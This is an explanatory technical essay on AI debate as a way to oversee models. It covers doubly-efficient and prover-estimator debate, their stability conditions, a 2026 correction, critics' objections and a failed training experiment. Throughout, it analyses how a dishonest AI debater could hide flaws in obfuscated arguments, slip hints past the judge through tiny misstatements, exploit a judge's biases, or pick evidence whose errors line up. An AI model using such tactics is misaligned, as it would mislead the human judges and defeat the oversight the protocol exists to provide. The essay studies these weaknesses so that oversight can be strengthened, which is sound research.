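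The random draws use the probabilities that Alice stated, so a debate that Bob never stops is equivalent to running the procedure with a slightly different judge, whose probabilities are Alice's. If Bob lets no misstatement of 1/*d* or more pass, the condition ensures that the probability of a "yes" verdict changes by less than *K*/*d*. Brown-Cohen and colleagues set *d* to 150*K*, rounded up, which keeps the change below 1/150. Alice can't exceed this limit by choosing where to put her misstatements or making them all err in the same direction, because the condition covers every judge that close to the real one.

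It also excludes some useful procedures. The paper's motivating example is a legal contract, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. Suppose a contract passes only if the judge approves all of its 1,000 passages. If the chance of approving each passage falls from 100% to 99.9%, the chance that the contract passes falls to about 37%. *K* is about 1,000 for this procedure.

A designer could lower *K* by building repetition into the procedure. If 90% of people judge any given passage correctly, asking 101 people about each passage and following the majority lowers *K* to about 4. (Both values of *K* are illustrative calculations, not results from the paper.) Repetition doesn't make a passage less sensitive if people are evenly split on it.

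### Twenty million answers to one question

An honest Bob estimates each probability himself and stops the debate if his estimate differs from Alice's by 1/(2*d*) or more. The judge then collects *r* = 192*d*² log 100 answers and rules for Bob if the share of "yes" answers differs from Alice's probability by at least 1/(4*d*). The judge's threshold is lower than Bob's to allow for sampling error. If Bob's estimate and the judge's are both within 1/(8*d*) of the truth, the judge upholds every objection that an honest Bob makes. If Alice is honest and her estimate is also within 1/(8*d*) of the truth, the judge rejects every objection to it.

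With *K* = 1, *d* is 150 and the judge's threshold is 1/600, or about 0.17 percentage points. The judge needs 192 × 22,500 × log 100 answers. The paper doesn't state the base of the logarithm, but its proof treats *e*<sup>−log(100*T*)</sup> as 1/(100*T*), which is correct only for the natural logarithm, so the total is about 19.9 million. If Alice says that 75% of people would find a clear flaw in a caffeine study, the judge has to ask almost 20 million people about it, and Alice wins if between 74.83% and 75.17% of them say yes.

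This is too many answers to collect in a real survey, but much of the number comes from a proof that wasn't optimized to keep it small. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives the same accuracy with about 3.3 million answers. The proof also limits the shift to 1/150, but the honest debater would still win more often than not with a limit of 1/15. Together, the two changes reduce the number to about 33,000. These improvements aren't in the paper, and 33,000 is still a lot of people to ask about one step.

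The theorem shows that the number of answers needed doesn't depend on the length of the argument. It grows with the square of *K*, so *K* = 10 takes about two billion answers. Running the procedure once with real people instead takes at most *T* answers and gives the right verdict more than two-thirds of the time. With the paper's constants and *K* = 1, a disputed debate therefore saves human effort only if the procedure contains more than about 20 million judgments. Brown-Cohen and colleagues state this condition without the constants, requiring *K* to grow more slowly than the square root of *T*.

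The judge needs these answers only during training, and only when Bob disputes a step. After training, developers would trust Alice's answer unless Bob objected.

The honest debater wins with probability at least 3/5. The 2/5 that a dishonest Alice can reach has three parts:

- up to 1/3, because the procedure itself can return the wrong answer that often
- 1/150 from misstatements too small to dispute
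- 6% from unlucky samples

Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict reduces the total. About 130 independent repetitions bring it down to 1%.

*Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, a public code repository, contains a computer-checked version of the theorem and its proof in Lean 4, a language in which software verifies every step of a proof. It covers the protocol's correctness and the number of questions each participant asks, but not memory use or other running time. It also treats the random draw as a fixed part of the protocol, so it doesn't check the two debaters' joint draw. Its condition on *K* is slightly weaker than the paper's because it only has to hold for the input being debated. The constants also differ, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers who are unsure to trust the ones in Lean. Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*,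 called the theorem "fairly simple" and the paper "just a baby step".

### Which errors the protocol tolerates

The protocol handles independent noise in the judge's answers, because averaging many answers removes it. The protocol also handles misstatements by a dishonest Alice, because Bob disputes the large ones and the K-Lipschitz condition limits the combined effect of the small ones.

It is much less forgiving of an honest Alice who makes a mistake. With *K* = 1, she has to predict the share of "yes" answers to within about a tenth of a percentage point to be safe. If she states 75% when the true figure is 74%, Bob can stop the debate there and will almost certainly win, even if that step hardly affects the outcome. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that their model may overstate how well debaters can predict people, and they leave open whether approximate predictions could be enough.

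The guarantee also covers only the verdict. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) shows that Alice can convey something else, such as a hint about who is to blame for an unsafe bridge, through misstatements that are too small to dispute and barely change the verdict.

The protocol can't correct a judge whose average answer is wrong. Suppose 70% of people would see a flaw in a study that has none. The average of twenty million answers would be very close to 70%, and Alice would lose if she stated the true answer, 0%. This isn't an error under the theory's definition of truth, which depends on what the procedure would return with these people as judges.

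The K-Lipschitz condition limits the effect of small biases in the judge's answers. If all the judge's probabilities are within one percentage point of what they should be, the verdict's probability is off by less than *K* points. But the condition doesn't prevent one large error from changing the verdict completely. If the judge is certain of the wrong answer to a single question, the largest difference on the right-hand side of the condition is 1, which allows any change in the verdict when *K* is 1 or more.

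How easily a debater can exploit such a question depends on who writes the procedure. In the caffeine example, the researcher writes it before the debate starts, so the debaters have less room to choose which questions the judge answers. In another version of the protocol, Alice proposes the procedure herself and justifies it step by step. She could then make her whole argument depend on a question that people reliably get wrong.

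In their conference slides, Brown-Cohen and colleagues list this kind of exploitation as a topic for future work. The paper poses two versions of the problem. In one, the judge is wrong on a limited set of questions, which could be the worst possible ones. In the other, the judge is wrong on random questions.

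## Prover-estimator debate and its stability condition

Doubly-efficient debate avoids obfuscated arguments by making Alice write out her whole argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, June 2025) proposes prover-estimator debate, which returns to splitting one claim at a time. Bob estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true, which is easier than finding the false one, as he had to in earlier recursive debates. Alice then chooses which subclaim to pursue. To benefit from that choice, she has to know that one of his estimates is wrong and in which direction, so a flaw that neither debater can locate doesn't help her.

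The main theorem in the first version was wrong because of an error in the definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and became co-authors of the corrected version of July 2026. The correction also changed the rewards and the bounds.

### The rules

The debaters argue about a yes-or-no question and share an aggregation rule, *M*<sub>*D*</sub>. The tree has width *q* and depth *d*, and rounds count down from *d* at the top to 0 at the leaf. The designers choose a number ρ (rho), which sets how fragile an argument they will accept, and set the reward ratio *r* to 1/ρ.

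Alice answers the question first. Bob then states the probability that the right answer is "yes". A random draw with that probability produces a "yes" or a "no", and Alice receives a small reward, *r*<sup>*d*+1</sup>, if it matches her answer. Each later round *k* starts with a current claim and Bob's estimate *p*<sub>*k*</sub> that it is true:

1. Alice says whether *p*<sub>*k*</sub> is too low, too high or about right.
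2. She breaks the claim into *q* subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability to each of the 2<sup>*q*</sup> possible combinations of true and false subclaims.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities picks one combination, and *M*<sub>*D*</sub> turns it into an answer to the claim, 1 for true or 0 for false.
5. If Alice said "too low", she receives *r*<sup>*k*</sup> times the answer minus *p*<sub>*k*</sub>. If she said "too high", she receives the negative of that amount, and if she said "about right", she receives nothing. Bob receives the opposite of whatever she gets.
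6. Alice picks one subclaim. It becomes the next claim, along with the probability that Bob has just given it.

In round 0, the judge answers the last claim directly, and this answer takes the place of the random draw.

Steps 4 and 5 check whether Bob is consistent. Suppose he rated a claim at 30%, but his probabilities for its subclaims imply 80%. If Alice said that 30% was too low, she gains half of *r*<sup>*k*</sup> on average. She had to say whether it was too low or too high before she saw his new estimates.

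Since *r* is less than 1 and *k* counts down, the stakes in each round are ρ times as high as in the round before. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a blog post on the first version, uses the inverse ratio, which is greater than 2.

At the leaf, Alice must give the judge the evidence without memory of the debate. She can't adapt the evidence to the path the debate took, so her answers at different leaves must form one consistent argument. Cross-examination served the same purpose in the trials with human debaters.

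### A flaw hidden among ten subclaims

Suppose Alice's claim is false. She breaks it into ten subclaims, all of which must be true for the claim to hold. Exactly one is false, and neither debater has any idea which.

Bob rates the main claim at 0%. He says that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. Each subclaim is then 90% likely to be true, but there is no chance that all ten are, which agrees with his 0% for the main claim. Alice therefore gains nothing from the consistency check. If Bob had given ten independent estimates of 90%, they would have implied a 35% chance that all ten are true, and Alice would have gained from the check. This is why Bob states probabilities for whole combinations of subclaims.

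Alice now picks a subclaim, which is probably true. If it is, Bob's 90% estimate is off by 1/10. She breaks it into ten more subclaims, again hiding the flaw in one of them if it is there. Bob gives a 90% chance that all ten are true and a 1% chance to each of the ten cases where exactly one is false. These estimates agree with his earlier 90% and make each new subclaim 99% likely to be true. If Alice picks a true one, he is off by only 1/100.

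Suppose the judge checks this last subclaim. If Alice says 99% is too low, she gains 0.01 in 99 debates out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, so she breaks even on average. She also breaks even on average if she says it is too high. In the older recursive debate, where Bob has to guess which subclaim to attack, the same trick would have won her 99 debates out of 100.

### Why an honest Alice needs stability

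The same estimates are also a problem when Alice is right. Suppose her argument has this shape and she knows that all of its subclaims are true. A dishonest Bob can still give the same estimates. He is completely wrong about the main claim, but only 10 percentage points off on the first ten subclaims and one point off on the next ten. Because his estimates are consistent, Alice gains nothing until the judge confirms the last subclaim, when she receives 0.01.

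The honest Alice therefore gets 0.01 every time, and the dishonest Alice gets the same in 99 debates out of 100. With 99 subclaims per claim and three levels of splitting, the honest Alice would get about a millionth. The main claim counts as true only if every subclaim is true, so many small doubts add up to certainty that it is false, and Bob can lie about it with almost no penalty.

The stability condition limits how fast doubts can add up. Let *z* be the correct answers to a claim's subclaims *y*, and let *p* be any probabilities Bob might state under which each subclaim gets the wrong answer with probability at most ε. The decomposition is *ρ-stable* at that claim if, for every ε > 0 and every such *p*,

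P<sub>*z*′∼*p*</sub>[*M*<sub>*D*</sub>(*x*, *y*, *z*′) ≠ *M*<sub>*D*</sub>(*x*, *y*, *z*)] ≤ ρ · ε

Here *x* is the original question and *z*′ is a set of answers drawn from Bob's probabilities. The condition requires Bob's error on the claim to be at most ρ times his largest error on any subclaim. It must hold at every claim the debate might reach in Alice's tree.

Suppose a claim holds only if all *q* of its subclaims are true, and they are all true. Then ρ is *q*. Bob can give each subclaim a probability ε of being false and arrange his probabilities so that no two are false at once. The probability he gives to at least one being false is then *q*ε.

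A majority rule can be much more stable. In the earlier majority vote, 66 of the 99 subclaims are true, and the result flips only if at least 17 of those 66 get wrong answers. If Bob's probabilities flip the result with probability *P*, the average number of wrong answers among the 66 is at least 17*P*. That average is also at most 66ε, so *P* is at most (66/17)ε, and ρ is about 3.9. With only 50 true subclaims, one wrong answer is enough to flip the result, and ρ rises to 50. Li and colleagues treat this kind of stability as equivalent to fractional block sensitivity.

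With ρ at 3.9, if Bob rates a true claim at 0% and stays consistent, he must be off by at least 26 points on some subclaim, 6.6 points on some subclaim one level down, and 1.7 points on another one level below that. An honest Alice can follow the largest error down the tree to the judge.

Bob might prefer to be inconsistent early, when the stakes are low. The reward ratio is chosen so that this doesn't help him, because his error can shrink by a factor of ρ at each level while the stakes grow by the same factor. Adding up Alice's rewards shows how this works. Let *e*<sub>*k*</sub> be Bob's error on the current claim in round *k*, and suppose Alice always names the right direction and picks the subclaim on which he is furthest off. By stability, his subclaim estimates imply a probability for the current claim that is within ρ*e*<sub>*k*−1</sub> of the truth. On average, she therefore receives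 at least

*r*<sup>*k*</sup>(*e*<sub>*k*</sub> − ρ*e*<sub>*k*−1</sub>) = *e*<sub>*k*</sub>/ρ<sup>*k*</sup> − *e*<sub>*k*−1</sub>/ρ<sup>*k*−1</sup>

This can be negative in a single round. But when the rounds are summed, each negative term cancels the positive term of the next round, and the judge's answer in round 0 adds *e*<sub>0</sub>, which cancels the last negative term, leaving *e*<sub>*d*</sub>/ρ<sup>*d*</sup>. The opening reward adds (1 − *e*<sub>*d*</sub>)/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup> on average, so the total is at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup> whatever Bob does, since ρ is at least 1. Bob keeps the total lowest by telling the truth from the start.

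### What the 2025 definition missed

The original condition was called (ε, ρ)-stability. Bob gave his probabilities one subclaim at a time, each conditional on the answers to the earlier ones. When the correct answers are fixed, the condition was

|P<sub>*z*′∼*p*</sub>[*M*<sub>*D*</sub>(*x*, *y*, *z*′) = 1] − *M*<sub>*D*</sub>(*x*, *y*, *z*)| ≤ ρ · ε

for a chosen ε and a ρ below 1, whenever each of Bob's *conditional* probabilities was within ε of the truth. An error at one level therefore had to become smaller at the level above.

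Limiting each answer's conditional probability of error keeps wrong answers from clustering. The next answer is wrong with probability at most ε, no matter how many earlier answers were wrong. If ε is 1% and 66 of 99 subclaims are true, the chance of getting 17 of those 66 wrong is practically zero.

Bob can instead say that each paper is very probably right, but that if one is wrong, many others are too. He can then rate every true subclaim at 99% and still give the conclusion a 3.9% chance of being false. The old condition gave an honest Alice no guarantee against such estimates. The new one covers them, because it limits only each subclaim's overall (marginal) probability of getting the wrong answer, however the errors are correlated.

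Correlated doubts also rule out any ρ below 1, unless the conclusion doesn't depend on the subclaims. If it does, Bob can put probability ε on a combination of truth values that flips the conclusion, and the remaining probability on the true combination. Stability can therefore slow the growth of errors from one level to the next, but it can't make them shrink.

### Estimates that Alice can't tell from the truth

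If Alice is dishonest, she won't try to make her argument stable, so the soundness guarantee has to hold without stability. It relies on Bob's estimates instead.

The right estimates for Bob were easy to see in the ten-subclaim example, but Alice usually has some idea of where her argument is weak. For example, her subclaims about one kind of evidence may be false more often than the rest. Bob's estimates must account for any such pattern that she could exploit.

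Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that suitable estimates exist, using a property called indistinguishability. Any test Alice can run on the subclaims, Bob's estimates and a set of answers must give nearly the same average result over many questions, whether the answers are the true ones or a random draw from Bob's estimates. Alice's way of choosing a direction and a subclaim amounts to such a test, so if Bob's estimates have this property, her average gain in each round is close to zero.

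To prove that such a Bob exists, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start by giving every combination of answers the same probability. Whenever Alice has a test that separates these estimates from the truth, they adjust the estimates to reduce the difference. This method is online gradient descent, and a standard result about it limits the number of adjustments needed, however large Alice's neural network is. Bob's final strategy is to make these adjustments in order by consulting a copy of Alice, and he doesn't need to know which subclaims are true.

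Finding the right adjustments requires the true answers at every step, so nobody can run the procedure in practice. The proof shows that a fairly small Bob exists, but training has to find him.

### What the theorems guarantee

Theorem 6.1 combines the two halves. Its completeness part assumes that Alice's decomposition is *𝒜-provable* on all but a fraction γ of questions, where 𝒜 is the set of strategies available to her. A decomposition is 𝒜-provable if a single strategy in 𝒜 gives the right answer to the original question and to every subclaim in the tree, and can supply the evidence at the leaves. The completeness part also assumes that the decomposition is ρ-stable on all but a fraction γ of questions.

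- *Completeness*: on at least 1 − 2γ of questions, an honest Alice receives at least 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup> on average, even against a Bob with unlimited computing power.
- *Soundness*: for every strategy Alice might use, some Bob holds her average reward to at most P[Alice's answer is right]/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup> + η.

The soundness bound comes from the opening reward. Later rounds give Alice almost nothing, so her reward depends mainly on how often her first answer matches Bob's draw. Because his estimates behave like the truth, this is, on average, how often she is right. The small extra amount η is the most she can gain from remaining flaws in his estimates.

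If an honest Alice can offer only an unstable argument, Bob can keep her reward low even though her claim is true. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because the protocol can't distinguish true claims from false ones when the argument is unstable. They also point out that Alice needs only one stable decomposition per question, and that training should teach her to prefer it because the unstable ones lose.

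Making η smaller requires a larger Bob. He needs a circuit of size

O(*q* · 2<sup>3*q*</sup> · *n* · *d*² / η²)

where *n* is the length of the question and each gate may consult Alice. The factor 2<sup>3*q*</sup> comes from handling every combination of answers. For *q* = 10 it is about a billion, and for *q* = 99 it is about 10<sup>89</sup>. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore treat *q* as a small constant and claim an advantage only for large problems with very stable decompositions.

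The reward guaranteed to an honest Alice can also be tiny. With three levels, it is about 1/227 when ρ is 3.9, and about 1/96,000,000 if all 99 subclaims must be true at every level. Bob's η has to be smaller than this reward to be useful, so the size of his circuit grows with ρ<sup>2*d*</sup>, while the full tree has *q*<sup>*d*</sup> leaves. On these bounds, the protocol saves work in deep trees only if ρ is below the square root of *q*, a condition that an argument never meets if every step must be true.

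### Training towards an equilibrium

Theorem 6.2 turns these bounds into a prediction about trained debaters. It uses a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which the leader commits to the best strategy available given how the follower will respond, and the follower then plays the best response to it. In this protocol Alice has to lead, because Bob's strategy is built from copies of a fixed Alice. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that she always learns against a Bob who has adapted to her current strategy.

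Let ε now stand for a target error rate. Suppose Alice's decompositions are 𝒜-provable on all but a fraction ε/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup> of questions, and stable on all but the same fraction. Suppose also that neither player could gain ε/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup> or more by switching strategies. Then Alice answers more than 1 − 5ε of questions correctly. With ε = 0.01, this is more than 95%. (The first version gave 1 − 4ε, or 96%.)

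The argument compares Alice's payoff from honesty with her payoff at the equilibrium. If she were honest, she would earn nearly 1/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup>. If she is wrong on a fraction γ of questions, Bob can hold her to about (1 − γ)/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup>. The difference, γ/ρ<sup>*d*+1</sup>, cannot exceed the small allowances in the theorem, because otherwise she would switch to being honest.

These allowances are strict. With ρ = 4 and three levels of splitting, Alice may lack answers on at most one question in 25,600, and the same limit applies to unstable decompositions.

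The guarantee also holds only on average over the distribution of questions used in training. Bob's estimates have to withstand Alice's tests on average, so she may still be able to spot his mistakes on a rare kind of question. The theorem doesn't restrict which 5% of the answers may be wrong. The errors could be harmless, or they could be concentrated where a wrong answer does the most damage, which is a problem for the safety case built on debate. Li and colleagues' later protocol aims for a guarantee on every question.

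In principle, developers could use Alice's average reward to check whether training had worked, since that average stays below a known threshold if she is often wrong. But this assumes that training has produced a Bob close to the one in the proof. Against a weaker Bob, Alice could earn a high reward with wrong answers.

Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train both debaters on questions about long reading passages. Alice and Bob started as copies of a one-billion-parameter language model, and larger commercial models stood in for the judge. Guan and Hou trained Bob after every batch to bring his probabilities closer to the judge's answers, and Alice after every fifth batch to increase her reward.

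Neither Alice nor Bob learned much. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%, and his errors fluctuated without a clear trend. Alice's average reward was mostly negative, and training barely changed her behaviour. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were supposed to support, and Bob rated nearly everything close to 50%.

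Guan and Hou don't regard this as a refutation of the theory. They attribute the failure to a mismatch between the game's incentives and the way language models learn, and argue that it isn't a matter of scale. Their evidence for this is weak because the models were small, the debates were shallow and the judge's answers were noisy. Alice also hardly changed, so the results can't show which strategies the rewards favour. Guan and Hou didn't test obfuscated arguments.

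### What Bob has to know and the judge has to get right

A commenter on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the theory assumes they have the same abilities, as they would if they were the same model or similar ones. He thought that if Bob can also see Alice's reasoning or the information she works from, she shouldn't be able to hide things from him. A stronger or very different Alice could make arguments that Bob can't defend against. He concluded that any result of this kind needs some version of the assumption that Bob knows what Alice knows.

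The theorem makes this assumption by letting Bob consult Alice at every gate of his circuit. If she knows that the third of ten subclaims is false, he can use her knowledge to rate it low. If he can't use her knowledge and rates every subclaim at 90%, she can choose one she knows is true, say that 90% is too low, and gain every time.

The judge's answers also matter because the theorems, like those for doubly-efficient debate, treat them as the truth. Another commenter, Charlie Steiner, gave the example of a judge who finds pleasant-sounding claims likely and unpleasant ones unlikely. Alice writes the subclaims and chooses which one to pursue, so she can lead the debate to a question on which the judge contradicts himself. Bob then loses either for disagreeing with the judge or for being inconsistent.

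Irving accepted that this is a serious problem. He asked separately whether the full tree would give a safe answer if people worked through all of it despite their errors, and whether training with debate finds that answer. Prover-estimator debate addresses the second question, but if the judge is biased, even the full tree may give an unsafe answer. He was particularly concerned about using such methods to supervise AI systems that do safety research, because people like to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

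### Barnes's objections

Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but thought that the word "avoiding" in the title was misleading. In her view, the result shouldn't change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break claims into parts. (The 2026 version keeps the title, but its abstract claims only that the protocol mitigates the problem.)

Jacob Pfau, who has written on related problems with Irving, asked her why. He suggested that she might already have thought of obfuscation as a threat to completeness alone, in which case the paper should still be significant news to most people who knew about the problem. Or she might have thought that proving a small Bob exists was too weak a result to matter in practice.

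Barnes didn't think the protocol solved the examples she had started from. She had always wanted to know how to tell some honest arguments from obfuscated ones. Ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated gives soundness, but it doesn't answer that question. An honest Alice who relied on one of the fragile physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano wrote out would get very little reward in a prover-estimator debate.

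She also objected that the 2025 stability condition, which has ρ below 1, excludes every argument in which errors accumulate, including any proof that needs all of its steps. The corrected definition allows such arguments, but her objection still holds in practice, because when ρ equals *q*, the honest Alice's guaranteed reward is even smaller than Bob's chance of finding a single flaw by picking subclaims at random.

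Irving agreed with her overall assessment. Barnes thought the important condition was a combination of stability and compactness (the argument not being too large), and that one could be traded against the other. Irving added 𝒜-provability as a further condition. Without it, he said, one could rewrite any problem in an algebraic form that spreads each answer over many redundant values. There would then always be plenty of independent evidence, but Alice couldn't work it out.

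Barnes saw two ways debate might still succeed. One is that the problem rarely comes up, either because obfuscated arguments are hard to construct in practice or because debaters can usually support what they know with a compact and stable argument. She thought her honest debaters might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. But she knew of likely exceptions. For example, a model that has learned to translate a language without ever seeing a translation may have no argument for its answers that a person could follow.

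The other is a protocol that detects when the debaters would know which part of an argument contained a flaw. For example, a mathematician can quickly tell whether a proposed step in the proof behind a test for prime numbers is sound, even though the whole proof fails if one step does. By contrast, nobody has any such sense of where to look for a factor of RSA-2048. An honest Alice gains nothing from this difference in prover-estimator debate, because ρ depends only on the aggregation rule and the correct answers.

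Pfau wanted to measure how often stable arguments can be found. He proposed questions such as whether a particular textbook uses one theorem to prove another, with the textbook's proof visible to the debaters but hidden from the judge. A dishonest debater could present a different valid proof, so checking the mathematics wouldn't show which proof the textbook uses. The debaters would have to argue about which proof is more natural, and Pfau wasn't sure what would count as independent evidence for that.

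## Stable arguments built from independent evidence

In prover-estimator debate, an honest Alice with an unstable argument has to find a more stable one or accept almost no reward. The 2025 version of *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* gave the only known general method for making arguments more stable. The method replaces each judgment at the bottom of an argument with a majority vote over several independent pieces of evidence, then takes another vote at every level above.

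### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

This approach is much older than AI debate. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, von Neumann (1956) asked how to build a reliable machine when any of its parts may fail. He first presented the work in lectures in 1952. His machines were circuits of simple logic gates. According to Gács (1986), each component in his model had a constant probability of failure.

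The simplest remedy is to build three copies of a circuit and add a component that reports what the majority of them say. Suppose each copy is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, and the voting component fails with probability δ. The reported answer is then wrong with probability

δ + (1 − 2δ)(3η² − 2η³)

The expression in the second bracket is the chance that at least two of the three copies are wrong. If the copies are wrong 5% of the time and the voting component fails 1% of the time, the reported answer is wrong about 1.7% of the time. Voting throughout a long computation therefore keeps errors from accumulating, provided the components are reliable enough. If the voting components fail more than one time in six, the chance that the output is correct falls towards 50%, no matter how often the machine votes.

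A circuit that ends in a single component can't be more reliable than that component. Von Neumann avoided this limit by sending each signal along a bundle of wires and reading the bundle as a whole. *Lectures on Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms* (Leverentz and Thomas, 2018) explains that with enough redundancy, a designer can drive the probability of error to zero. Warren McCulloch, whose work on networks of neurons had helped raise the problem, recalled in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann still wasn't satisfied, because acceptable reliability required better neurons than he could expect in real brains.

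### A vote at every level

In a debate, a program applies the aggregation rule, so the voting step doesn't fail. But the judge's answers can be wrong, and Bob can state doubts about any subclaim.

Let 𝒪\* be a judge who is always right, and let 𝒪 be the actual judge, whose answers vary at random according to a distribution 𝒫. A problem is *s-supported* if every judgment in the original argument has *s* pieces of evidence, *v*<sup>1</sup> to *v*<sup>*s*</sup>, that would all agree with that judgment if the judge made no mistakes. Each piece is a question for the judge, and the actual judge must nearly always answer it correctly, whatever the answers about the other pieces are:

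P<sub>𝒪∼𝒫</sub>[𝒪(*v*<sup>*j*</sup>) = 𝒪\*(*v*<sup>*j*</sup>) | all other answers] > 1 − ε/(4*n*)

Here *n* is the length of the question under debate, and ε is the largest doubt that Bob may cast on any answer. The words "all other answers" express the independence requirement. Even if the judge gets four pieces of evidence wrong, the fifth must still be almost certain to be right.

Theorem 8.3 in the 2025 version covers problems whose answers have proofs that the judge's answers allow a program to check in *n*<sup>*c*</sup> steps. If such a problem is *s*-supported with

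*s* = Ω(*c*<sup>*d*</sup>)

where *d* is the depth of the tree, then voting turns it into a new problem with two useful properties. The new problem has the same answer as the original one with probability at least 1 − ε/(4*n*). It also has a decomposition that is (ε, 1/2)-stable, in the sense of stability that the 2025 version used, with at least the same probability.

The amount of evidence grows so quickly because the votes are nested. The construction replaces each subclaim with a majority vote over κ copies of it, where κ is roughly proportional to *c*. Each copy needs fresh evidence, because copies that shared evidence would fail together. Each copy also has its own subclaims, and each of those needs κ copies too. After *d* levels, a single judgment from the original argument has become κ<sup>*d*</sup> pieces of evidence. Voting only at the bottom would require far less evidence, but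 the argument would then have no protection against Bob's doubts about the claims higher up.

With five copies per vote, a judgment needs 5 pieces of evidence in a tree with one level, 125 with three levels, and almost ten million with ten. The three-level tree with 970,299 leaves would need about 121 million pieces. The judge still looks at only one piece, but all the others have to exist, and Alice has to know the right answer to each. Voting therefore gives up compactness for stability, the trade-off that Barnes described. In her view, the important question is how fast one learns which debater is dishonest while exploring the tree.

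The theorem also requires very reliable evidence. If ε is 1% and the question is 1,000 bits long, the judge may get each piece wrong at most once in 400,000 times. Evidence this reliable hardly needs a vote to correct it. The proof uses votes mainly to limit the effect of the doubts that Bob adds.

Suppose a claim requires all ten of its subclaims, all ten are true, and Bob gives each a 1% chance of being false, independently. His estimates then imply a 9.6% chance that the claim is false. If five pieces of evidence support each subclaim, and Bob independently doubts each piece by 1%, the chance falls to about 0.01%. (These figures, and the other worked examples below, are illustrative calculations that don't come from the paper.)

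### Bob doesn't have to doubt independently

The July 2026 correction undermines this construction, and the corrected paper omits the theorem. The proof relies on the old limit on Bob's conditional doubts. Without that limit, he can say that several pieces of evidence will fail together.

In the example with ten subclaims, Bob can concentrate his doubts by saying there is a one-in-six chance that exactly one of the ten votes has gone wrong, with three of its five pieces of evidence false. He says he has no idea which vote or which three pieces. Each piece of evidence is then false with probability 1/6 × 1/10 × 3/5 = 1%, and the claim is false with probability 16.7%. If Alice had used the ten subclaims without voting, 1% doubts about each subclaim would have let Bob argue for at most a 10% chance that the claim is false.

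So under the corrected definition, voting makes this argument less stable. The bound on how fast doubts can grow from one level to the next, ρ, rises from 10 to 16.7. According to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, training needs on the order of ρ<sup>*d*</sup> debates before it gets a useful signal. With three levels, that is about 4,600 debates instead of 1,000.

The condition has to hold for any probabilities Bob might state, so it doesn't help Alice that her evidence really is independent. Designers can't simply require Bob to treat the pieces as independent, because he needs correlated estimates to protect himself against an Alice who hides one flaw among ten subclaims. The protocol provides no way to determine in advance which kind of Alice he is facing.

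Votes still help when they replace an "all must be true" rule rather than sit underneath one. If a claim needs all five of its supporting pieces, ρ is 5. If any three of the five are enough and all five are true, ρ is only 5/3. An honest debater who knows several separate routes to a conclusion can therefore still make a stable argument. But there no longer seems to be a mechanical way to make an arbitrary fragile argument stable by adding evidence underneath.

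### When five pieces of evidence fail together

Stability is how hard it is to overturn the result of a vote, so a very stable result can still be wrong.

Suppose each of five pieces of evidence is wrong 10% of the time. If the errors are independent, the majority is wrong only when at least three pieces are, which happens about 0.9% of the time. Now suppose a shared cause makes all five wrong 5% of the time, and other, independent errors bring each piece's error rate to 10%. Anyone who checked the pieces one at a time would see the same error rate as before, but the majority is now wrong about 5.1% of the time, six times as often. Using 101 pieces instead of five lowers this only to 5.0%, and adding more evidence with the same shared cause cannot lower it below 5%.

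The paper otherwise has the advantage that soundness doesn't depend on stability. Voting removes this advantage because it changes the question the debate settles. The soundness theorem now covers the vote's answer, which matches the answer to the original question only if the pieces of evidence don't fail together. The 2025 version acknowledges that safety then depends on independence, and that the protocol doesn't check for it.

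Bob can't correct for a flaw that all five pieces of evidence share if the judge won't notice it. Suppose he suspects such a flaw and rates the claim as probably false. Alice says that his estimate is too low, the judge accepts whichever piece the debate reaches, and Alice collects the reward. Bob therefore does better by predicting the judge's mistake than by reporting what he believes.

### Letting Alice choose the evidence

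Pieces of evidence can share a cause of error by accident, but this is more worrying when Alice finds the evidence herself, because she can look for pieces that will fail together. Five studies may all reanalyse one dataset, or five experts may have learned the same mistaken fact from one textbook. Alice could also ask the judge five differently worded questions that all trigger the same bias, so that one systematic error produces the whole majority.

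Alice doesn't need the errors to share a cause. Suppose 50 pieces of evidence bear on a judgment, each independently wrong 10% of the time, and Alice has to present five. If at least three of the 50 are wrong, which happens about 89% of the time, she can include three wrong ones and win the vote. With only 20 to choose from, her chance is about 32%. If she had to take five at random, it would be 0.9%. The errors in the original 50 are accidental, but her selection turns them into strategic ones. To do this, Alice must know which pieces are wrong, or at least which ones favour her.

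Brown-Cohen and Irving recognise that anyone who relies on evidence being independent needs some reason to believe that it is. They ask whether a person who sees three pieces of evidence for a claim could accurately judge whether they are independent, and leave the question to experiments.

One could make independence a separate subclaim, so that Alice has to defend it along with the vote. In the example where three of five pieces are enough, this raises ρ only from 5/3 to 8/3. Judging independence is the harder problem, because a person can't do it from the pieces alone. It depends on where they came from and on what else Alice found and decided not to show. The person would need to see her search, and she could obfuscate an account of that too.

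### Where independent evidence might be found

According to the corrected paper, ρ should be small in fields that combine many uncertain pieces of evidence, such as empirical science and law. This seems right for stability, since a clear majority among studies of a drug, for instance, is hard to overturn. The independence of the evidence is more doubtful, because drug trials can share a sponsor or a way of measuring the outcome, and journals' preference for positive results skews the published record.

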